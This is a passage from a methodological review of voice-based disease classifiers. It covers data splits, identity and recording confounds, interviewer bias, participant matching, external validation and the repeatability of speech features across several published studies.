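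Little agreed that classifiers can get the diagnosis right by recognising people, but argued that the problem is then the confound, which researchers should find and remove instead of changing the split. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, for example, a classifier can diagnose by age under either kind of split. A rule requiring speaker-independent splits could make matters worse, because readers might trust a confounded study merely for following the rule. Little suggested trying both splits and treating an unexpected gap between the results as a warning.

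### The replies

Varoquaux accepted that changing the split measures the effect of a confound without removing it, and that it can cause underfitting. But Varoquaux argued that a doctor who recognises a patient with a chronic disease will be tempted to repeat the earlier diagnosis, and that a program will do the same. A program meant for new patients therefore has to be tested on patients it was not trained on.

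Varoquaux treated the speaker's identity as a variable Z that affects the relationship between the recording and the diagnosis. For a program meant for new patients, the relevant error is an average over all possible values of Z, including people outside the study, so each speaker's recordings belong in either the training set or the test set, but not both. For a program that follows a known patient, Z is already known, so that patient's recordings belong in both sets.

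Saeb's team replied that a recording-level split would let a program "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses, because nose length is enough to identify individuals in a small group. They conceded that a speaker-independent accuracy can mislead, but thought it more likely to be too high than too low, because developers see the test results and adjust their methods. They also suggested that start-ups based on diagnostic research with recording-level splits would lose value.

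### Which claims hold up

Little and Saeb's team mean different things by "new data." In Little's model, the next recording comes from someone already in the study, and a recording-level split correctly estimates how well the program will label it. But a clinic would use the program on people who weren't in the study. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated Little's model with no disease effect, and a recording-level split gave an AUC of 0.89, even though the program could not have diagnosed anyone outside the simulated group.

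The low correlation between successive recordings does not make the argument sound. It measures whether a person's recordings rise and fall together around that person's average. The calculation subtracts the average itself, which is largely what a program uses to recognise people. If a man's pitch varies randomly around 100 hertz and a woman's around 200, the correlation is zero for both, but a program could still tell them apart every time.

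Little was right that underfitting occurs. In the tapping data, speaker-independent results were weak with 22 people and much better with 290. But underfitting alone cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of split in the voice data. Shuffling the diagnoses removes the disease pattern the model could learn, so an AUC near 0.95 on shuffled labels has to come from recognising people.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis make another, weaker argument against underfitting. On the telemonitoring data, their random forest did worse than their linear model on new patients, and they took this to rule out a model that was too simple. But Little's concern was that the training data lack part of the pattern, and a more flexible model cannot learn the missing part.

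The speaker-independent accuracy remains valid even when the classifier underfits. A classifier trained on only 30 people will make the same kinds of mistakes in a clinic as it made in testing. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the speaker-independent error stayed close to the true error even with very few people. The accuracy is too low only as a forecast of what the same method could achieve with a larger corpus. To make that forecast, a team can train on 20, 40 and 80 speakers and plot how the speaker-independent accuracy rises.

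The advice to remove the confound is sound in some cases. Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, pooled Parkinson's voice recordings from three laboratories with different proportions of patients, so a program could gain accuracy by recognising the laboratory. A random forest scored 90% on test data with the same imbalance and 57% on test data without it. They then resampled the training data to remove the link between diagnosis and laboratory, giving more weight to recordings whose diagnosis was uncommon in their laboratory. The retrained classifier scored 69% on the balanced test data.

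This method cannot remove identity confounding, because it needs both diagnoses within each laboratory. If each speaker is treated as a laboratory, all of a speaker's recordings have the same diagnosis, so the weights are all equal and the resampled data are as confounded as before. Adversarial training also left much of the information about speakers' identity in place in the depression experiment. Splitting the data by speaker is therefore the dependable safeguard against identity confounding.

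Chaibub Neto and colleagues would allow a recording-level split if their test found no sign that the classifier recognised people. This exception has little practical value, because they could not devise even simulated data with a disease effect but no identity confounding. The test is more useful for checking results already obtained with a recording-level split. A journal reviewer can ask for it, since it needs only the existing data and a few hundred rounds of training.

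### Following a known patient over time

Speaker overlap is legitimate when the program will be used on people whose earlier recordings it already has. A clinic might want to know whether a patient's Parkinson's disease has worsened since last year, and the patient's own earlier voice is then a useful comparison. The split by time that Saeb and colleagues recommend for monitoring follows from their general rule, that the split should match the intended use:

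| Intended use | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing new patients | Some speakers | Other speakers |
| Following known patients | Each patient's earlier recordings | The same patients' later recordings |
| Diagnosing at a new hospital | Some hospitals | Other hospitals |

A random split would make monitoring look easier than it is. If a patient is ill on Monday and Wednesday, a program that has both recordings can predict Tuesday's label without detecting any illness, but in real use it would not yet have Wednesday's recording.

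Yan, Simons and Urovi (2026) faced this problem in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*. People with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) recorded themselves daily on a phone for three months, and a program had to tell stable days from flare-ups. Its AUC was 0.89 under a recording-level split of 8,704 recordings from 56 people, but 0.62 under a speaker-independent split.

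The two AUCs are not directly comparable. For the speaker-independent split, Yan and colleagues kept only the 21 people who had recordings from both states, and used equal numbers of stable and flare-up recordings from each person. The larger set also included 35 people recorded in only one state, whom the program could label correctly just by recognising them. Neither split was by time, so neither AUC measures how well the program would warn a known patient of the next flare-up. The 0.89 is probably too high an estimate of that, and the 0.62 may be too low, because it comes from five people whose earlier recordings were not available to the program.

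The permutation test does not directly apply to these data, because a person's label changes from day to day. As another check, Yan and colleagues used software to convert every recording to the same voice. The AUC under the recording-level split fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which they took as evidence that the classifier had relied on speaker identity. However, the AUC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.44, under the speaker-independent split, where recognising speakers could not have helped. The conversion probably damaged some signs of illness as well as disguising the speaker.

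Even a split by time can flatter a program, because many patients stay much the same. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, propose comparing a monitoring program with a rule that always predicts each person's usual state. They call the reduction in error "user lift":

user lift = error of the personal rule − error of the program.

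They tested the idea on data from students and other volunteers, predicting stress and happiness from phone location. In one dataset, the personal rule of always guessing a person's usual state was wrong about happiness 16.5% of the time, and the best program was wrong 18.7% of the time, a user lift of about −2 points. The program was not significantly better than the personal rule in any of their six comparisons. About 77% of the studies they reviewed had not made this comparison. These studies covered mood and stress, mostly in healthy people, so patients whose condition fluctuates more may be harder to predict from their usual state.

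A person's last known score is sometimes a better guess than their average. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared simple rules like these on seven health-app datasets, and using the last score worked best in four. The simple rules sometimes matched or outperformed untuned machine-learning models.

If a study splits its data by time and its program beats both personal rules, the result supports the claim that the program can follow change, over the period tested, in patients whose data it was trained on. The result doesn't show that the program can diagnose new patients, and the study should not quote its accuracy beside accuracies from diagnostic studies. If the program needs a month of recordings and clinical scores from each patient before it works, the study should state this as part of the method.

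Monitoring has its own confounds. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) identifies differences between people as the main threat in studies that compare patients with controls. When each patient serves as their own comparison, the threat comes from differences between occasions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that some mPower participants usually did the phone tasks in the morning before taking their medication and later in the day after taking it. One participant tapped faster after taking the drug but also tapped faster later in the day, so the improvement could have come from the medication, the time of day or both.

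## When recording conditions or demographics reveal the diagnosis

Keeping each speaker's recordings on one side of the split stops a classifier from recognising individuals, but it doesn't protect against a difference that separates all the patients from all the controls. Suppose the imagined team records its 50 patients on a laptop in a hospital ward and its 50 controls with a headset in a university office, then trains on 80 speakers and tests on the other 20, ten from each group. The ward's ventilation hums behind every patient, so a classifier that has learned only to detect the hum will get all 20 right, even though none of them were in the training data. In a clinic that records everybody in the ward, the same classifier would label everybody as having the disease.

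A recording confound is a difference in microphone, room, file format, task or interviewer between people with and without the diagnosis that can reveal who has it. Differences in age, sex or the symptoms that led people to volunteer can have the same effect, because they also change how a person sounds.

Patients and healthy volunteers are often recorded under different conditions, since patients are usually easiest to record in a hospital and volunteers somewhere else. Mairesse, Maniaci and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders*, reviewed 88 studies of voice disorders and found that the makers of older databases had often recorded healthy and disordered voices under different conditions. In a more recent case, described in *Comparator Loss* (2025), people who expected to lose their voice recorded themselves through a website, while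 the researchers recorded healthy volunteers under more controlled conditions. The researchers acknowledge that a model could partly learn to recognise the recording conditions.

### Diagnosing people from their silence

If a classifier can tell patients from controls by the parts of a recording where nobody speaks, it is probably using something other than speech. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, tested for this in two corpora of people with dysarthria. Both were meant for developing speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can help, but many teams have since used them to test diagnostic classifiers.

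They first estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background. In UA-Speech it averaged 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for patients, so relative to the speech, the noise was about 13 times as strong in the patients' recordings as in the controls'. In TORGO the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. Some of this gap could come from the disease, since a weak voice lowers the ratio even in the same room.

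Schu and colleagues then separated speech from non-speech and trained seven kinds of classifier on each, leaving out one speaker at a time. These are the accuracies for four of them, in per cent:

| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, ComParE features | 81.0 | 84.5 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| Support vector machine, summary of the sound spectrum | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
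| Neural network trained on spectrograms | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Most of the classifiers did at least as well on segments without speech as on segments with it. Frozen wav2vec was close to guessing on both, which Schu and colleagues attribute to its training on a large amount of noisy speech. On TORGO, the spectrogram network correctly classified 71% of speakers from their speech alone and 91% from whole recordings, so the background helped it considerably. In UA-Speech, about 70% of the recording time contains no speech.

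The best-known demonstration came two years later and concerned the Pitt recordings. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, named the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. They kept one recording per participant, which rules out speaker overlap. They used the timestamps in the transcripts to cut out the silences, joined each person's silences into one clip, and fine-tuned wav2vec on the first 35 seconds. For comparison, they did the same with a Mandarin corpus and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had reduced the noise in the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

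| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, after the team's own noise reduction | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | – | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | – | 61.3 |

The 63.1% accuracy on silence from the Pitt recordings after noise reduction is probably no better than guessing. The selected recordings came from 168 people with Alzheimer's disease and 99 controls, so a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be correct for about 63% of them. Removing steady background noise therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the cue.

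Liu and colleagues also trained a model on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's speech alone. Its predictions matched the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. The interviewer did not have Alzheimer's disease but was in the same room and on the same recording as the participant. In the Mandarin corpus, the predictions matched 64.1% of the time, not far above the 59% that would result from labelling every recording a control.

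These results cast doubt on any high accuracy from the original Pitt audio. Liu and colleagues list earlier results of between about 82% and 94% on the original recordings, compared with 73% to 79% from audio alone on the two competition datasets. The studies used different methods, so noise may explain only part of the gap. The noise can raise a model's accuracy only if the model's features capture it, so it cannot help a classifier that works from transcripts alone. Luz and colleagues cite two earlier models that used only acoustic features from Pitt and had accuracies of 64% and 62%.

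### Whether a classifier uses the cue when it also has speech

Accurate diagnosis from silence alone shows that the recordings contain a usable cue, but a classifier that also has speech might ignore it. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding noise or echo to the ADReSSo recordings and counting how often a trained classifier changed its diagnosis. In the most extreme case, noise changed 51% of the diagnoses and echo changed 8%. Noise levels in the original recordings did not differ significantly between patients and controls, so comparing only the two groups' averages would not have revealed the classifier's sensitivity to noise.

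The 51% comes from a classifier built on the first layer of the speech model, whereas diagnosis worked best from the twelfth, and the heaviest noise was as strong as the speech. Noise can also disrupt a classifier that never used noise to tell patients from controls. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these classifiers are fragile than that their original accuracy was inflated. However, Kopar and colleagues found that non-speech audio from ADReSSo still predicted the diagnosis better than chance, which agrees with the 61.3% in the earlier study. The organisers' noise reduction seems to have weakened the confound without removing it.

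### Silence in five more corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise* (September 2026), Melanie Jouaiti and Ning Ma tested how widespread the problem is. They used four corpora with patients and controls, and a fifth, UCLASS, in which all 128 speakers stutter. Because UCLASS has no healthy speakers for comparison, they tested whether a classifier could tell its recordings made in a clinic from those made at University College London.

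They trained the same classifier on the first second of each recording, on the non-speech parts joined together, and on the whole recording. They did this with and without noise reduction, and with three feature sets (ComParE, eGeMAPS and wav2vec). They used about 80% of speakers for training and 20% for testing, with no speaker in both groups. Each cell below gives the weighted F1 for the three feature sets in that order. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size.

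| Corpus and task | Whole recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 0.72, 0.82, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.71 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.76, 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.61, 0.66, 0.66 |
| Extended DAIC, depression | 0.66, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.66, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.60, 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's | 0.72, 0.69, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.54, 0.48, 0.62 |
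| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 0.87, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.59, 0.46 | 0.87, 0.60, 0.54 |

Classifiers scored higher on silence than on whole recordings in TORGO and UCLASS with every set of features. The 0.89 for UCLASS does not measure diagnostic accuracy, but it shows what could happen in a study that recruited its patients at one site and its controls at another. In MDVR-KCL, by contrast, classifiers using ComParE features scored 0.87 on whole recordings and 0.52 on silence, so there is little sign that background noise reveals the diagnosis in that dataset.

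The TORGO scores are unreliable because they come from about three test speakers. Jouaiti and Ma used one split and report no confidence intervals. Their finding is believable mainly because Schu and colleagues had already found the same thing by testing on every TORGO speaker in turn. MDVR-KCL has about seven test speakers, and its scores can also be unstable. Noise reduction raised the ComParE score on its silence from 0.52 to 0.87, although it should have removed cues.

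The depression scores are weak evidence either way. Of the 275 participants in Extended DAIC, an enlarged version of DAIC-WOZ, 209 were not depressed, so labelling everyone as not depressed would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Most scores for whole recordings and for silence are close to this. The first second also scored the same as the whole recording, to two decimals, with all three sets of features. That would be a strange coincidence, and the study does not explain it.

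In TORGO and DAIC, about 85% of recordings have no speech in the first second, so a classifier's good score on that second alone points to a confound. In NeuroVoz, only 10% of recordings start without speech. Classification from the first second was about as accurate as from the whole recording, but this may just mean that a second of speech is enough for diagnosis.

NeuroVoz is harder to interpret for another reason. Its makers report recording everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment, yet the silences predicted Parkinson's disease nearly as well as the whole recordings did with two of the three sets of features. The room may have differed in some way that nobody noticed. But the stretches between words also contain breaths, swallowing and the ends of words, and Parkinson's disease makes the voice quiet and breathy. Jouaiti and Ma used software that counted a stretch as speech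 only when its confidence score was fairly high, so some weak speech may have ended up in the "silence", and the classifier could then have been detecting the disease itself.

Noise reduction cannot show whether a classifier relies on background noise or the patient's breathing, because it can remove faint breaths as well as a hum. A recording of the empty room before each session could, because it would contain the background without the patient. Breathing is an unlikely explanation for the Pitt recordings, because classifiers could also predict the diagnosis from the interviewer's speech.

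### The interviewer's questions

An interviewer can reveal the diagnosis by reacting to the participant. In the DAIC-WOZ corpus, a human operator in another room chose what the animated interviewer, Ellie, would say from a list of 191 prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in their paper *DAIC-WOZ*, trained classifiers on transcripts of either Ellie's prompts or the participants' answers, and tested them on 35 interviews. Their better model had an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.88 from the prompts alone and 0.85 from the answers. Combining the two gave 0.90, then the highest published score from text on this corpus.

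These scores correspond to 31, 30 and 32 correctly classified interviews out of 35. The important result is that a classifier could do about as well without using anything the participant said. The differences are too small to show that the prompts are more informative than the answers.

Burdisso and colleagues examined which words the model relied on. Most came from the second half of the interview, where the interviewer, Ellie, asked about mental health. Ellie might ask anyone whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, but only a "yes" led to questions such as how long ago that was and whether the person still went to therapy, so these follow-up questions revealed the answer. A second model scored 0.84 on the second half of Ellie's prompts and 0.60 on the first.

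Unlike a ventilation hum, a past diagnosis is relevant to present depression. But the participant has already disclosed it, and the operator has already chosen questions in response. A program that relies on those questions adds nothing to the interview and would fail if the interviewer asked everyone the same ones.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to two more corpora. One was ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 64 depressed and 52 healthy Italians. The groups were matched by age, gender and education, and the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. One model still scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. Matching participants on demographics therefore does not remove bias introduced by the interviewer.

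The interviewers' words in ANDROIDS came from automatic transcription of the gaps between the participants' turns, which may have introduced another cue to the diagnosis. In a published excerpt from another corpus that the team transcribed in the same way, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of a conversation about emotions. Speech recognisers sometimes invent such phrases when given silence or noise, so the model may have learned partly from pauses or background sound.

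Watawana and colleagues also tested the models on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews that had not been used to choose settings. The model trained on Ellie's prompts scored 0.62, down from 0.88, and the same type of model trained on the answers scored 0.59, down from 0.85. The other type of model scored higher with the answers (0.68) than with the prompts (0.53). The scores on the 35 interviews were high partly because both studies had used those interviews to pick the best version of each model.

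Leaving out the interviewer's turns is an easy but incomplete precaution. If the interviewer asks about therapy, the person will talk about therapy, so the answers still partly reveal the questions.

### Age, sex and the reason people volunteered

Speakers' characteristics can also reveal the diagnosis. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) gives the example of a Parkinson's classifier whose features respond to sex but not to the disease. If most of the patients are men and most of the controls are women, the classifier will look like a useful diagnostic tool.

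Even a modest age difference between patients and controls can inflate a classifier's accuracy. In NeuroVoz, the average ages of the two groups differ by seven years. If ages within each group had a standard deviation of nine years, ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.71. A classifier can only roughly estimate age from a voice, so it would gain less than this, but age could still account for some of its accuracy.

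Recruitment can create a much stronger link. The clearest evidence comes from the UK government's study of COVID-19, in which 67,842 people recorded a sentence, coughs and sharp breaths on their own devices. All had taken a laboratory test, which was positive for 23,514. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 93 earlier papers on diagnosing the infection from sound, 44 of which reported a score above 0.90. They fixed their analysis plan in advance. The figures below are for the spoken sentence, which gave the best results.

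The classifier's AUC was 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838 to 0.854) on a random split with no participant in both the training and test sets. Many of the volunteers came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. Asking participants only whether they had any symptoms would have given an AUC of 0.85, about the same as the classifier's.

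Coppock and colleagues then built a test set of 907 infected people and 907 uninfected counterparts. According to the study's 2022 preprint, they matched people on age in ten-year bands, gender, recruitment route and six yes-or-no health questions, including whether they had a cough, a sore throat or asthma. In this set, asking about symptoms does not help identify who is infected, and the classifier's AUC was 0.619, with an interval of 0.594 to 0.644.

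| Test group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the symptom question | AUC of the audio classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 96% | 27% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 93% | 93% | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The fall from 0.85 to 0.62 slightly overstates the effect of matching, because the two figures come from classifiers with different training data. The classifier that scored 0.619 on the matched set scored 0.800 on an unmatched one, so matching lowered its score by 0.18. Matching the people in the training set as well raised the score only to 0.635.

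The remaining 0.62 is above chance, but may not reflect infection. Coppock and colleagues tried two methods of detecting unmeasured confounds, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms. Both suggested that such confounds explained some of the remaining performance, though the team does not consider the results conclusive.

One objection is that matching on symptoms removes part of the disease's effect on the recordings. COVID-19 causes coughs, so a classifier that picks up a cough in someone's voice is detecting a real effect of the infection. The matched AUC therefore measures how much sound reveals beyond what people could report about themselves, rather than how well sound detects COVID-19. That was the relevant measure for a government that could ask people about their symptoms. Coppock and colleagues accept that sound might still be useful for passive monitoring, or when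 people have a reason to lie.

They also compared the classifier with a fuller checklist of symptoms, health conditions and demographic details. In the simulated general population, the checklist had an AUC of 0.757, sound alone 0.733, and the two together 0.787. Adding sound to the checklist therefore produced a statistically significant gain of 0.03, so the title's "no evidence of improved" screening is a little too strong if it refers to the combination. But when they weighed infections prevented against unnecessary isolation, neither the checklist nor the combination was better in every situation.

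The checklist also outperformed sound on recordings from an earlier study, *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.68. Han and colleagues had roughly balanced their groups by age and gender, but 84% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others.

For most diseases in this literature, a team should match patients and controls on age, sex and recording device, whatever the purpose of the program. Matching on symptoms needs more thought. If a team studying Parkinson's disease chose only controls who were as hoarse as the patients, it would remove some of what the program is supposed to detect.

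### How a team can check its own corpus

The silence-only baseline, which tests whether a classifier can predict the diagnosis from the parts of a recording without speech, needs no new data. Researchers use a speech detector to find the non-speech segments, listen to a sample to check that no voice remains, and join each person's segments together. They then train and test the same classifier on the same split. Pauses are a symptom of Alzheimer's disease, so the clips should not reveal how long the silences were. Researchers should compare the resulting accuracy with that of always giving the same answer, as well as with 50%.

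If the score on silence is high, the accuracy on speech should not be trusted until someone has found the cause. A low score does not rule out an effect of recording conditions or demographics. A microphone that dulls high frequencies may alter every word but leave hardly any trace in the silence of a quiet room. Silence also contains no information about the interviewer's questions and little about the speaker's age.

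A metadata-only baseline fills some of these gaps. The team trains a simple classifier on everything it knows about a recording except the sound: age, sex, site, device, file format, date and reported symptoms. If this classifier does as well as the speech classifier, the speech may have added nothing. The COVID-19 study would have looked like a success without this comparison. The baseline can include only what the team wrote down, so it would not have revealed the problem with noise in the Pitt recordings unless someone had noted the room or equipment for each session.

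*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) describes a version of the shuffling test for speaker recognition that assesses confounding. Suppose four of seven people aged over 65 are patients, as are two of nine younger people. The program shuffles the diagnoses within each age group, so there are always four "patients" among the older people and two among the younger. The shuffled diagnoses are still linked to age, but within each age group they have no link to the disease. A classifier that could detect only the age group would have an AUC of 0.68 on them. An average AUC well above 0.5 over many shuffles therefore shows how much a classifier can gain from age. The age groups have to be narrow. In the mPower data, some of the confounding found with four groups was not found with three.

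If noise reveals the diagnosis, researchers can try to remove it or make it equal across groups. Noise reduction worked well on Pitt, but classifiers still scored 0.71 to 0.74 on TORGO's silences afterwards. *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024) estimates the noise in one group's recordings and adds it to the other group's, so that it no longer indicates the diagnosis. They report that this reduced the problem in both UA-Speech and TORGO. The method cannot correct for differences in age or in the interviewer's behaviour.

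Matching participants after data collection can exclude most of them. In the COVID-19 study, the unmatched test set had 11,121 people and the matched one had 1,814, or 16% as many. The same proportional loss would leave NeuroVoz with 18 of its 112 speakers. Matching on fewer characteristics would keep more of them, but small studies do better to match during recruitment, as Coppock and colleagues also advise.

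Recording patients and controls under one protocol prevents more of these problems than any later correction can. Researchers should use the same room, microphone, software and instructions for everyone, and alternate between patients and controls throughout the study so that a new microphone or a noisy month affects both groups. Interviewers should ask everyone the same questions and, where possible, not know who is a patient. Some differences will remain, because an interviewer can often guess the diagnosis once the person starts to speak.

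## Whether the accuracy carries over to other recordings and to clinics

Recording patients and controls under one protocol makes the comparison within a corpus fair, but a clinic will have its own microphones and rooms, and its patients may speak another language. External validation means testing a finished model on speakers recorded by other people, in another place or with another protocol. A speaker-independent split cannot replace this, because its training and test speakers come from the same corpus.

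In their 2026 review of Alzheimer's detection, Huang and colleagues use probabilities to describe what can change between a study and a new setting. X is a recording's features and Y is the diagnosis. A covariate shift changes P(X), how often each combination of features occurs, for example when the microphone is different. A label shift changes P(Y), the share of people with each diagnosis. A concept shift changes P(Y|X), the chance of a diagnosis given the features, for example when two hospitals use different diagnostic criteria.

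A covariate shift can lower accuracy even if the recordings still contain the sign of disease. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, averaging 0 for controls and 2 for patients, and the threshold is 1. Sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUC is 0.92. If a new microphone adds 1 to everyone's score, the AUC stays at 0.92, because patients outscore controls as often as before, but sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 50%. The clinic could restore both to 84% by raising the threshold to 2, though it would need some local recordings with known diagnoses to find the new threshold. If the AUC itself drops towards 0.5, no threshold will help. An external test should therefore report both the AUC and the accuracy at the original threshold.

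Huang and colleagues think a model should withstand changes in equipment, population, site and diagnostic question, as well as the passage of time and the routines of a working clinic. Most of the studies they reviewed tested models on new equipment or, less often, at a new site. Tests on a different population are rarer, though Rutowski and colleagues ran one for depression with mismatched ages.

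### Models that did badly on another corpus

A held vowel contains no words, so it should be the easiest kind of recording to use across countries. However, most studies of held vowels in Parkinson's disease used a single corpus, according to *Do Phonatory Features Display Robustness to Characterize Parkinsonian Speech Across Corpora?* (Favaro, Cao and colleagues, 2023). Teams also tend to choose the same few corpora. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* counted 29 datasets in 69 studies, and 19 of the studies used PC-GITA, the Colombian corpus of 100 speakers.

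*On the inter-dataset generalization of machine learning approaches to Parkinson’s disease detection* (Hireš, Drotár and colleagues, 2023) tested two common approaches on four datasets, including PC-GITA, a Czech corpus and an Italian one. One approach was a deep neural network, and the other measured voice features and passed them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Performance was excellent within a single dataset but deteriorated rapidly on new data. Hireš and colleagues called the results "very unsatisfactory", even when they mixed the datasets.

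The result on mixed data is the more worrying of the two. A model may fail on a new dataset because the recordings were made with a different microphone, but mixed training data includes examples from every source. The features that separated patients from controls in one dataset may not have separated them in the others, which would happen if some of those features arose by chance in a small sample or from the way one team recorded its controls. The datasets may also have differed in how ill the patients were.

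In the review by Huang and colleagues, the clearest external test for Alzheimer's disease is a study by Chafouleas, who trained BERT, a language model, to classify transcripts from one collection and tested it on another, in both directions. Accuracy was 62.6% on ADReSS, where guessing would score 50%, and 66.7% on COMPASS-ND. A different language model, adjusted and tested on ADReSS, scored 81.3%. The two studies used different methods, so the change of collection may not explain the whole 19-point gap.

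Several other tests in the review use recordings more closely related to the training data than their descriptions suggest. ADReSS and ADReSSo both come from the Pitt recordings, so their speakers described the same picture for the same research project, and some could be in both datasets. Huang and colleagues describe a transfer from ADReSS to ADReSSo as a move between corpora, and report that one team's language models scored over 90% on it. Another team prepared its method partly on Pitt and then scored 89% on ADReSSo. The organisers of both competitions withheld the test diagnoses so that entrants could not use them to choose settings, but the scores still don't show how a model would do on another project's recordings.

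### Models that carried over, and the help they had

Some models have kept a useful part of their accuracy on new speakers. The best evidence in the Alzheimer's review concerns Storyteller, a test in which people retell a story and a program measures how closely their words match the original, along with their vocabulary, timing and voice. Its developers built the models on one group of participants and tested them on another, more diverse group from ADNI4, a large American study of Alzheimer's disease. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on whether people took the test at home or in a clinic and on whether they had Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. (The main text of the review attributes this range to pairs of languages, but both of its tables describe it as a test on new cohorts.)

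The result may have carried over because retelling a story is also a memory test, which a psychologist could score by hand. A program that counts the remembered details depends less on the microphone than one that measures the sound of a vowel, and it measures memory, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. The result is better evidence that a good test can be scored automatically than that the disease can be detected from the voice alone.

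Models trained on vowels have also had some success. *Robust language independent voice data driven Parkinson's disease detection* trained a neural network on held vowels in Spanish or Italian and tested it on the other language. Its best accuracies were between 65% and 80%, higher than in any earlier study that had tried this with vowels. These are the best of several results, so a typical one would be lower. Even so, they suggest that the vowels contain some sign of the disease, unless both corpora share the same recording confound.

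Other models needed data from the new setting before they worked. Huang and colleagues describe a system by Wang and Wu that was developed on the English recordings of ADReSSo and then classified Chinese speakers with an accuracy of 86.7%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The system used five labelled Chinese examples from each group to correct what the review calls a "polarity inversion" between the languages. Apparently the English model's scores were reversed for Chinese speakers, so without the correction it would have done worse than chance.

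The adjustment, known as domain adaptation, is legitimate, and a hospital could do the same with a few of its own patients. But the 86.7% is then the accuracy of the model with local tuning, and a hospital that installed the model without the tuning should not expect the same accuracy. We can infer from the three percentages that there were two controls for every patient, but not how many people took part. If there were 30, the Wilson interval for the accuracy would run from 70% to 95%.

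Data from another language can also supplement a small local corpus. Fraser and colleagues raised the AUC on French speakers from 0.85 to 0.89 by adding features from English transcripts. The gain could be due to chance because the corpus was small, but it suggests that English and French share some linguistic signs of dementia.

### Whether a person gets the same result twice

A model may also be less accurate on recordings of the same people made a few days later, because speech changes with tiredness, mood, a cold or the topic of conversation. If a feature varies as much between two recordings of one person as between two people, its value in a single recording is weak evidence about that person.

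Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person).

An ICC of 1 means that a person's value is the same in every recording, and an ICC of 0 means that recordings of the same person are no more alike than recordings of different people. By a common convention, an ICC of at least 0.50 is moderate and one of at least 0.75 is good.

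The ICC limits how accurately a feature can separate patients from controls. If the long-run averages of the two groups are d standard deviations apart, the gap in single recordings is d√ICC standard deviations. With d = 2, accuracy is 84% for a perfectly stable feature, 76% for an ICC of 0.5, and 69% for an ICC of 0.25.

Stegmann and colleagues (2020), in *Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications*, examined the repeatability of features computed by open-source software, which many researchers use because it is convenient. In a later study, *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, healthy adults recorded themselves over several days as they described pictures, either the same one repeatedly or different ones, and kept a spoken journal. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), which measure repeatability,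 ranged from −0.06 to 0.97. (An estimate can be slightly negative by chance.) With one recording, only pitch reached 0.75. When two recordings were averaged, five of the 11 features reached it with different pictures, three with the same picture, and one in the journal.

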